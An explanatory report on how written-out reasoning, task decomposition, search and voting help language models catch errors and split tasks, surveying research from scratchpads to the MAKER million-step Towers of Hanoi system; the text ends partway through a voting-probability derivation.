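# How chain-of-thought, tools and multi-agent interaction let language models check their work and break down tasks

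## What do self-monitoring and task decomposition mean for a language model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. The basic procedure has no step for checking the work or dividing a hard problem into easier ones. People do both routinely. Someone adding up a long bill will often total the food and drinks separately, then recheck a subtotal that looks too high. Since 2022, developers have partly made up for the missing steps by having models write out intermediate reasoning, call outside software, and exchange messages with other copies of themselves. Researchers still disagree about how much real checking and planning this produces, partly because they use the same words for different things.

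### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeated often enough, this yields an essay or a piece of software. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product of one-step predictions, where the bar means "given":

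P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The prompt is the text a user supplies to start the process. The context is the prompt plus everything written after it, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

A language model usually picks its next token partly at random. It gives each possible token a raw score, divides the scores by a number called the sampling temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between the scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and several methods for improving accuracy compare these runs.

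The generation loop has no step that checks a token against the facts or the rest of the solution before adding it. The probabilities measure how likely each continuation is, and a likely continuation can be false. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that a program that always picks the most probable answer will, by construction, assign its highest confidence to that answer. If this were the only signal available, the system could never detect its own mistakes.

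A token also stays in the text once the program has drawn it. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) presents a method that goes back over a window of recent tokens and sometimes replaces them, which brought relative gains of 5% to 10% on common benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model. Diffusion text models, a more thorough exception, start from a masked text and fill it in over several passes. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes how they can mask a doubtful token again and change it later. This report covers ordinary left-to-right models.

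Some argue that such models must fail on long outputs. If each token goes wrong independently with probability e, a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an average of one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token text is error-free only about 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption of independence. It argues that most of the risk sits in a small number of key tokens, and that later tokens routinely revise what earlier ones set up. The second point seems right. A model cannot erase "5 + 8 = 16", but it can write that the sum is wrong and continue from a corrected figure. A model can therefore check its work without a built-in checking step, but the check has to take the form of more text or come from something outside the model.

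More text can do this job because every later token depends on it. While a model computes a single token, information passes through its layers in one direction only. The only loop runs through the model's own output, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A written subtotal, right or wrong, is therefore available to every later step inside the context window, so the text acts as working memory. The same textbook describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues disabled a small internal workspace in a model. Performance fell much less on problems the model solved with written-out reasoning than on problems it had to solve silently, presumably because the text already held the intermediate results.

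### The monitoring-and-control loop

The standard vocabulary for self-checking comes from the psychology of memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits a thinking system into an object level, which does the work, and a meta level, which keeps a simplified model of how the work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the meta level starting, continuing or ending an action at the object level. A system needs both, because control yields no information about the work and monitoring alone can't change it.

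Monitoring can affect behavior even when it is inaccurate. In one of their experiments, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to stop only when they were sure they would recall it. They later recalled 49% of the items, so the sense of having learned the material that led them to stop studying was badly off.

Suppose a model has to total a bill for two dishes at $5 and $8 and two drinks at $4 and $3. It starts with the food and writes "5 + 8 = 16", which is object-level work that contains an error. It then writes "16 is too high for 5 and 8". This line is monitoring, because it gives information about the state of the work. Next, the model redoes the sum, which is control. It writes "5 + 8 = 13", adds 7 for the drinks and gets $20. If it had written the remark but carried on with 16, the monitoring would not have stopped it from reaching the wrong total of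 $23.

The object level and the meta level may correspond to different processes in a person, but in a language model on its own they are roles played by pieces of text, which the same network produces by predicting the next token. A program around the model, called a harness, can also take over part of the loop. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the object level is the model's attempts at a problem, and the meta level is its self-assessments plus a separately learned rule that decides what to do with them.

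Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, solving them separately and combining the results. In the bill example, the subtasks are the food total and the drinks total. The generation loop has no step for this either, so the division has to be written down by the model or imposed by a harness. Decomposition helps monitoring because each subtotal can be checked on its own, but an undetected error in one part carries into the combined answer.

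In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models pairs of simple worked sums, one sound and one with an error such as "5 + 8 = 16", and counted how often each model judged both correctly. The weakest model did so about 60% of the time, and one with extra mathematical training did so 99% of the time. The researchers then traced which internal components did the judging. The models relied heavily on components that compare whether the numbers in the text match on the surface. This comparison took place in the middle layers, but the models mostly worked out the actual sum in higher layers, so the judgment was forming before the right answer was fully available. When the researchers fed activity from the higher layers back into lower ones, the models detected errors markedly better. These models have between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, which is very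 small by current standards, and the result is best read as an example of how a model can do a sum well and still check it badly.

### Three tests for a claim of self-monitoring

A model that writes "let me double-check" may not be checking anything. Three tests help determine whether it is, and they apply to every method that follows.

- **Existence:** is there any signal about the work? In the example, something has to mark the food subtotal as doubtful.
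- **Information:** does the signal track correctness? The mark should fall on wrong subtotals more often than on right ones.
- **Effect:** does the signal change what happens next? After the mark, the model should redo the sum, call a calculator or stop.

A system can pass some of these and fail others. For example, a model can have an internal signal that carries no useful information about whether its answer is correct. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) detects almost perfectly that the context contains corrupted material, but does not predict whether the final answer will be wrong.

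*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) shows that a model's stated confidence can affect its later reasoning without indicating whether a step is correct. Theron had four small open models state their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. When Theron replaced that figure with 10%, the models repaired the error more often, so they could act on doubt they had not produced. The same low figure on a correct step made them abandon sound reasoning, and the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

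Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their probe separated right solutions from wrong ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but four ways of using the probe's output did not meaningfully improve accuracy. An outside observer could use the information to detect errors, but there was little sign that it could guide the model's reasoning.

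Control can also occur without monitoring. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) describes this as a blanket policy that treats correct and incorrect outputs alike. For example, telling a model to redo every sum twice may well raise its accuracy, but it gives no evidence that the model can tell correct sums from incorrect ones.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that a checker which inspects the text so far, and resets it after a deviation, can only slow the build-up of errors. The proof assumes that the checker never makes matters worse, but Theron's result on correct steps shows how easily a real one can. The proof also excludes qualities that depend on later text, such as whether an argument is coherent as a whole, because a checker can't judge them from the text so far.

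### The dispute over "metacognition"

Psychologists call monitoring and control together metacognition, but the word is used more loosely for language models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often apply it to "straightforward reflection and (feedback-driven) revision of model outputs". Others use it for a model's belief that a claim is true, or for an assessment of whether a model has some piece of knowledge. Liu and colleagues accept all these uses to cover the literature. Here the word means a monitoring signal together with control that uses it, because this narrower sense is more useful for judging evidence. A revised answer alone does not qualify, since a model may revise because it was prompted to.

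Researchers also disagree about whether anything language models do counts as self-monitoring. Some hold that models merely reproduce the look of self-reflection from human writing in their training data. Kumaran and colleagues offer some evidence against the strongest version of this view. They found that just after a model completes an answer, its internal activity contains an assessment of the answer that is partly independent of the probabilities that produced it. But when they showed the model Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions, it endorsed 98% of the right ones and also 68% of the wrong ones.

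Self-monitoring of this sort seems rudimentary. It means only that a somewhat informative signal exists and sometimes changes the model's next step. This does not require awareness, and Liu and colleagues likewise hold that metacognition does not require consciousness. They judge that language models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. Van Duijn and colleagues add that the evidence for control is weaker than the evidence for monitoring.

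### Three additions and what they cost

Three additions to the basic loop help a language model check its work and break down tasks, each in a different way. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, which gives it room to work through steps and check them. A tool call is structured text that makes outside software run and return a result into the context. A calculator, for example, can return 13 regardless of what the model had predicted. A multi-agent system consists of two or more model instances, each with its own context, that exchange messages or have their outputs combined. One instance could add up a bill while another checks it.

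All three also use more computation than a single direct answer, and extra computation can raise accuracy without any checking. Yuan and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 60% of a set of mathematics problems when it answered each once. When they sampled twelve solutions per problem and took the most common final answer, a method known as self-consistency, accuracy rose to 75%. This method doesn't examine solutions for errors, but it works because correct solutions tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do.

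A hypothetical self-checking method that uses as much computation as twelve solutions and reaches 70% accuracy would seem to show a ten-point gain from self-monitoring when compared with the single answer, but it would score five points below voting. A fair test therefore gives every method the same computation budget, usually counted in tokens or samples, and includes whatever the checker itself uses. When Yuan and colleagues used their probe to choose among the same twelve solutions, accuracy was 62%, far below the vote. Yet at least one of the twelve was correct for 88% of the problems, so a checker that could reliably recognise a correct solution would have beaten the vote by thirteen points.

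## Why does writing out intermediate steps help?

A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the next word is obvious or is the answer to a long calculation. If it has to give the total of a bill immediately after reading the items, the whole calculation must fit within that fixed amount. Writing the steps first spreads the calculation over many tokens and lets the model use the text as working memory.

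### From scratchpads to "Let's think step by step"

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write their working into a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They trained models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily as they got larger.

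The scratchpad didn't always help. When the researchers trained a large model on only 374 programming tasks to predict the output of real Python programs, it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without. More training data improved the scratchpad results, so the model probably had to learn the format before it could benefit.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write out intermediate steps without extra training. They used few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples followed by a new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In the new question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the tennis example gave only its answer, 11. When the example first worked out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 =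 11, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, eight such examples raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models of the time got worse with the examples. One with 8 billion parameters fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and the researchers noted that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. Models no longer need to be so large to benefit. The model that solved 60% of its mathematics problems in Yuan and colleagues' experiment has only 3 billion parameters.

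In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted the model without examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then gave the model's response back to it, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took what came next as the answer. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. The same model scored 15.6% with eight examples that gave only answers, and 48.7% with eight that also showed working. Most of the gain therefore came from getting the model to write steps at all.

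### Why the length of the chain matters

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text draws on information from earlier positions. All positions in the prompt pass through a layer at the same time, so a transformer is fast at work that splits into independent pieces. But a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it. A model with 50 layers can therefore carry out only about 50 rounds of computation that build on each other before it has to produce a token.

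Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation in sequence. Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times and asks where each cup ended up. The obvious method takes a thousand steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. A 50-layer model that answers immediately has only 50 rounds of computation, one per layer, however long the list of moves is. If it writes down the arrangement after every move, each arrangement becomes input for another pass through all the layers. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest chain of dependent rounds grows from about L to about L × T, which is about 10,000 rounds for 50 layers and 200 tokens.

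Three groups of researchers turned this picture into theorems by comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another. Three classes of problems matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, meaning one that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates include one that takes a majority vote of its inputs.
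- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

Under realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ and much smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question in August 2026. The claims below about what models can't do without a chain of thought depend on unproven beliefs like these.

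Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number to keep the set of possible values finite. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can answer all such problems directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the problem's length. With a chain of thought, a transformer with five layers is enough for expressions of any length. It rewrites the expression repeatedly, doing one operation each time, so (2 + 3) × 4 − 5 becomes 5 × 4 − 5, then 20 − 5, then 15. They also trained small transformers on these tasks and two other problems. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked solutions could solve the tasks and performed well on longer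 inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how long the chain has to be. Let n be the length of the input, t(n) the number of intermediate tokens, and CoT(t(n)) the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where TIME(x) means the problems a simple computer can solve in about x steps, and the upper bound ignores logarithmic factors. In other words, t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a computer, and they can't do much more than t² + n² steps' worth of work.

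Very short chains add little. If the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, roughly ten tokens for an input of a thousand, the model still can't determine in general whether a one-way road network connects two points (again under standard assumptions). A chain about as long as the input lets a transformer imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once while keeping track of a fixed number of possible situations. Tracking the five cups is one such task, with 120 possible arrangements. If the chain's length can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, although Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for that long is probably impractical.

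Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, obtained a similar result for models that, like real ones, store numbers with a fixed number of digits. With T intermediate tokens, such a model can reproduce any circuit of T gates. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, splits easily into parallel parts, and a single layer can solve its simplest version without a chain. The other three, including tracking rearrangements like those of the cups, seem to need one step after another. Models without a chain needed very many layers for these three tasks or failed altogether, while a small number of layers was enough for models with a chain.

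These theorems guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Some of the constructions use an idealised form of attention, the operation that moves information between positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the link to trained models a central challenge for the field. The proofs also assume that the model writes every step correctly.

### Extra tokens or useful text?

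Since a chain of thought makes a model run for longer, the gain might come mostly from the extra computation rather than from what the text says. Wei and colleagues tested this by prompting models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. This fits the serial account, because the model writes the same dot whatever it has computed, so the dot carries no result forward to the next position. The test isn't decisive, though, because nobody had trained these models to make use of dots.

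In a second control, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, and this also brought no gain. If the chain of thought helped only by making the model recall relevant knowledge, we might expect examples with reasoning after the answer to help too.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues instead that asking a model for steps constrains it to imitate patterns of reasoning from its training data, which looks like reasoning but isn't. One experiment supports the claim about imitation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced the numbers in the example solutions with random ones, so that a line might read "7 + 6 = 5". Accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. The model seems to have copied the form of the example solutions but not their arithmetic.

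The two accounts are compatible. Imitation may explain which steps a model writes, and the serial account explains why writing them down helps. A child who copies the method of long addition without understanding it still needs to write down the carry. The imitation account matters more on unfamiliar problems, where there is no good pattern to copy. In one modest test, PaLM had to join the last letters of the words in a name. Given examples with two-word names, it solved nearly all new two-word names but only 65.8% of four-word ones, so the procedure carried over to longer names with a considerable loss of accuracy.

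### Voting among several chains

Self-consistency, the voting method that outperformed the probe in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, makes the answer depend less on a mistake in any single chain. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a problem that asks how far a man rode between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he stopped first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. When PaLM always chose the most probable next token, it computed 60 − 20 and answered 40, ignoring the second stop.

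A five-sample vote could go like this:

1. The program runs the model five times on the same prompt at a moderate temperature.
2. The model writes five chains. One computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and computes 45 − 20 = 25. A third repeats the mistake and gets 40, a fourth reaches 25 again, and a fifth stops too early at 45.
3. The program discards the reasoning and keeps the final answers: 25, 25, 40, 25, 45.
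4. It returns the most common one, 25, which has three votes out of five.

Voting over 40 sampled chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4%. A fairer comparison, using LaMDA, set two votes over 40 answers against each other. LaMDA scored 17.1% with a single chain, 19.2% when the 40 answers came from shuffling the order of the examples in the prompt without random sampling, and 27.7% when they came from sampled chains. The variety of the chains evidently matters as well as their number. Wang and colleagues suggest that five or ten samples give most of the benefit.

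The share of samples that agree on an answer also works as a rough confidence score. On GSM8K, answers with high agreement were much more likely to be right. The model's own probabilities were less useful, because it assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong chains. Weighting each vote by its chain's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as counting all votes equally.

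But agreement measures how often the model reaches an answer, and a model can reach a wrong answer often. With enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer to the question, so additional samples correct random slips but reinforce a misreading that most samples share. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the wrong ones are scattered, the right one wins. But if the wording of the bike problem misleads the model into answering 40 in 60% of samples, and it answers 25 in the rest, a five-sample vote is wrong 68% of the time and a 41-sample vote is wrong about 90% of the time.

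Voting doesn't check the steps either. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM produced one chain that compared two population figures and correctly answered no. Wang and colleagues point out that the figures were not quite right, but the answer still counted in the vote. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't carry over directly to essays.

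### Which tasks benefit

The serial account predicts that chains help most when later steps depend on earlier results, and least when the answer needs only one step or a remembered fact. Early results mostly fit this prediction. The table shows accuracies from Kojima and colleagues for one version of GPT-3. Both columns use the same closing phrase, "The answer is".

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step |
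|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 22.7% | 79.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 12.5% | 40.5% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 53.8% | 87.8% |
| Shuffled Objects (who holds what after swaps?) | 29.7% | 52.9% |
| SingleEq (easy arithmetic) | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| AddSub (easy addition and subtraction) | 77.0% | 74.7% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions needing several facts) | 54.3% | 52.3% |
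| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 64.0% |

The prompt's closing phrase can greatly change the measured gain from writing out steps. The table shows that the model could do about as well on StrategyQA without any steps, once the prompt drew out its answer in a suitable way. With a different closing phrase, it scored 12.7% when answering directly and 54.8% when reasoning step by step.

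A chain can also lower accuracy. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues found that PaLM scored 85.8% when it answered directly and 81.0% with a chain. Voting raised the score to 88.4%, but it required many chains rather than one direct answer. In the other direction, Wei and colleagues found that PaLM did gain on StrategyQA when its prompt contained worked examples, so whether a chain helps depends partly on the model and the prompt.

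Sprague and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis, *To CoT or Not to CoT*, likewise found the gains mostly in mathematics and symbolic tasks. All these comparisons used models that answered directly unless prompted to write out steps. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of steps before answering, even when unprompted, so asking for steps presumably helps less. The 2022 figures are a poor guide to how much it would help these models.

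### Errors on the page

A plain chain of thought stores partial results and puts the steps in order, and it also shows the reasoning, so a person, a program or the model itself could find mistakes in it. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led LaMDA to wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was right except for a small error, such as a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. The other 54% contained serious misunderstandings. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had led to right answers, and two of those had reached the answer by chance.

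Writing out intermediate steps does not require the model to go back and check them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads preserve intermediate results without validating the move from one to the next. A plain chain of thought also does not keep alternative approaches open in case the current one fails.

Some errors are also hard to spot from the chain alone. One problem given to the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM describes a $40 grocery bill with a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. The model raised $40 to $50, added $3 and answered $53. Every sum it wrote is correct, so a checker has to go back to the question to find the missing tip.

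## How do models break a task into parts, and when does that pay?

The model that left out the $4 tip added up its list of charges correctly, but the list was incomplete. Any method that divides a task can fail this way, so it matters who chooses the parts. In some methods the person who writes the prompt chooses them, and in others the model has to work them out.

### Splits that a designer supplies

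A chain of thought divides a problem informally, and it tends to break down on problems with more steps than the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by giving the model the parts one at a time:

1. The prompt shows a few long problems divided into shorter ones, followed by the new problem. The model replies with a list of subproblems, easiest first.
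2. A program puts the subproblems to the model in order, adding each answer to the prompt before it asks the next question. The last question is the original problem.

To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", for example, the model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", and then only has to add "g". With two worked examples in the prompt, a version of GPT-3 got 74.0% of twelve-word lists right this way, against 31.8% with an ordinary chain of thought. Eight examples raised the chain-of-thought score only to 38.4%.

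The best-known result comes from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions, so that "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In one version, the test commands need longer action sequences than the training examples. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7% of these, compared with 16.2% for chain of thought.

The people who designed the prompts deserve much of the credit for this result. Both prompts contained the same 14 translation examples, but only the least-to-most prompt had eight more that showed how to divide a command. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains that eight were enough because a grammar of only 20 rules generates every SCAN command. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply a suitable split to new inputs, but it gives little evidence of whether a model could have found the split itself.

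*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives the model more control over the order of the parts. A "decomposer" model writes one subtask at a time and names a handler for it, which can be another prompt with its own examples, a search engine or a calculator. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", the decomposer has one handler split the name into words, another find the first letter of each word, and a third join "J" and "R". The decomposer receives each answer before it writes the next subtask, so the plan can depend on earlier results. The designer still writes the handlers and shows the decomposer how to use them.

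This arrangement lets the designer fix a weak part separately. GPT-3 was bad at picking out a letter by its position in a word, so the researchers split that subtask further, into listing the letters with their positions and looking up the right one. The decomposer can also call itself. To reverse a long list, it splits the list in half, reverses each half the same way and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. Once a piece is down to about three items, the model reverses it directly.

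Separate handlers did better even when Khot and colleagues wrote the whole letter-joining procedure into a single chain of thought, which suggests that the handlers did not help only by spelling out the procedure in more detail. On two sets of mathematics questions, adding a handler that corrected badly formatted answers raised scores by 14 to 17 percentage points, a gain that had little to do with dividing problems.

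### Plans that the model writes

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, let the model decide entirely for itself how to divide the task. They replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. The model does all this in one pass, with no examples and no program to manage the parts. They wanted to prevent omissions like the forgotten tip. In a GPT-3 model's step-by-step answers to 100 problems, they attributed 12 failures to a missing step, 7 to faulty arithmetic and 27 to misunderstanding the problem.

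Planning first raised accuracy on GSM8K only slightly, from 56.4% to 58.2%, or to 59.3% with a longer prompt that also told the model to pick out the relevant numbers and calculate carefully. Voting over ten chains of reasoning raised it much more, to 70.7% without a plan and 73.7% with the longer prompt. The most common errors were misreadings of the problem, and a plan based on a misreading does not help.

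Writing a plan in advance can also lower a model's success rate. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 as an agent, a model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it completed 32% of tasks when it chose one action at a time and only 17% when it wrote a detailed plan first. If one step of a fixed plan is too hard, the whole task fails.

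ADaPT therefore splits a task only after an attempt has failed:

1. An executor model tries the whole task and finishes by writing "task completed" or "task failed".
2. After a failure, a planner model divides the task into a few steps, usually three to five. It also states whether all of them have to succeed or whether one is enough. To find a mug, for example, the agent can look on the countertop or in the cabinet.
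3. The program treats each step as a new task and begins again with the executor, down to a maximum depth.

Here the model decides whether and how to split a task, while the designer supplies examples of basic skills and sets the maximum depth. The table compares the share of tasks this method completes with the shares for two alternatives. In Reflexion, the agent writes feedback on a failed attempt and retries the entire task. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and TextCraft is a game about making items from recipes.

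| Task | One action at a time | Reflexion | ADaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 43.3% | 57.5% | 71.6% |
| WebShop | 32% | 35% | 44% |
| TextCraft | 19% | 32% | 52% |

ADaPT and Reflexion made a comparable number of model calls, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference in their results. ADaPT also split harder tasks more. In the TextCraft tasks it solved, it used an average of 1.9 levels of decomposition for recipes with two levels of ingredients and 2.8 for recipes with three.

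The "task failed" message is a form of monitoring, and splitting the task in response is a form of control. The model's reports of success or failure closely matched the true outcomes in these games, but the games describe what happened after every action. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that models may judge their own success less well in other tasks, and suggest using outside checkers there.

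### Searching among possible steps

Sometimes a model can't tell which first step is right until it has tried several. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, studied this with the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers by basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The designers decided that a step should be one equation, so every solution takes three steps. The model's part is to suggest and judge the equations:

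1. The model proposes several equations. One possibility is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. It rates each set of remaining numbers three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether they can still make 24.
3. A program keeps the five most promising sets and asks for the next equation.

On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a chain of thought and 74% with this search. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation.

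Most of this gain remains when the two methods use similar amounts of computation. The search generated about 5,500 tokens per game, and 100 chains of thought generated about 6,700. A vote over the 100 chains solved 9% of the games. At least one chain was right in 49% of games, so even a perfect way of choosing among the finished answers would have scored 25 points below the search. The search did cost more money, though, at $0.74 per game against $0.47.

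Good proposals mattered more than good ratings in this game. Success was 64% when GPT-4 proposed the equations and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, and 31% when they swapped roles. Bad ratings can still hurt results. In small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise a correct word and rated it as impossible, so the program abandoned that branch.

Search adds little on tasks where the first step rarely leads the model astray. On samples of 100 questions, a simple version of search raised GPT-4's score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Later work has mostly made the search method more flexible. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), for instance, runs the same kind of search on a graph that changes during the search.

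### How errors compound

The tasks so far need at most a few dozen steps. On longer tasks, errors compound over steps just as they do over tokens. If each of s steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pˢ. With p = 0.99, that probability is about 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.00004 for 1,000. To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, a model needs a success rate of about 99.93% on each.

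The formula roughly fits the least-to-most results on joining last letters. A four-word list needs three joins, and the model got 94.0% of these lists right, which implies a success rate of about 98% per join. At that rate, the formula predicts 80% for a twelve-word list, which needs eleven joins, and the model scored 74%.

A falling success rate could explain a shortfall like this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they could fail only in carrying out the plan. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew. Long contexts were part of the reason, but models also became more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their earlier ones. Increasing model size alone did not prevent this second effect.

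Splitting a task into separate calls still requires every call to succeed, but it can help in two ways. Each call can start with a short context that contains none of the earlier reasoning, which may raise its chance of success, p. A short step also takes little compute to repeat, so a program can correct errors before the next step depends on them.

### One agent for each move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to its limit with a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

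To move the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must first move all the others out of the way, then move them back on top of it afterwards, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. Single reasoning models given the whole puzzle failed with far fewer than twenty disks, though researchers dispute what that failure means.

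MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, which knows only the rules, the previous move, the current position and this strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next agent. For each move, the program keeps collecting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. It throws away replies that are too long or have the wrong format, and asks again.

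To see how much the voting helps, suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that all wrong replies agree with each other. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that differ do less harm. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is

pʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − p)ʷ

Now turn every right vote in the series into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one. This mirror image ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

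pʷ × (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ

The series that ends correctly is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every correct ending has exactly one mirror image, so the overall chances of a right and a wrong decision are in the same ratio. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

P(right decision) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of a flawless run is this number raised to the power s. The table gives the results for all 1,048,575 moves.

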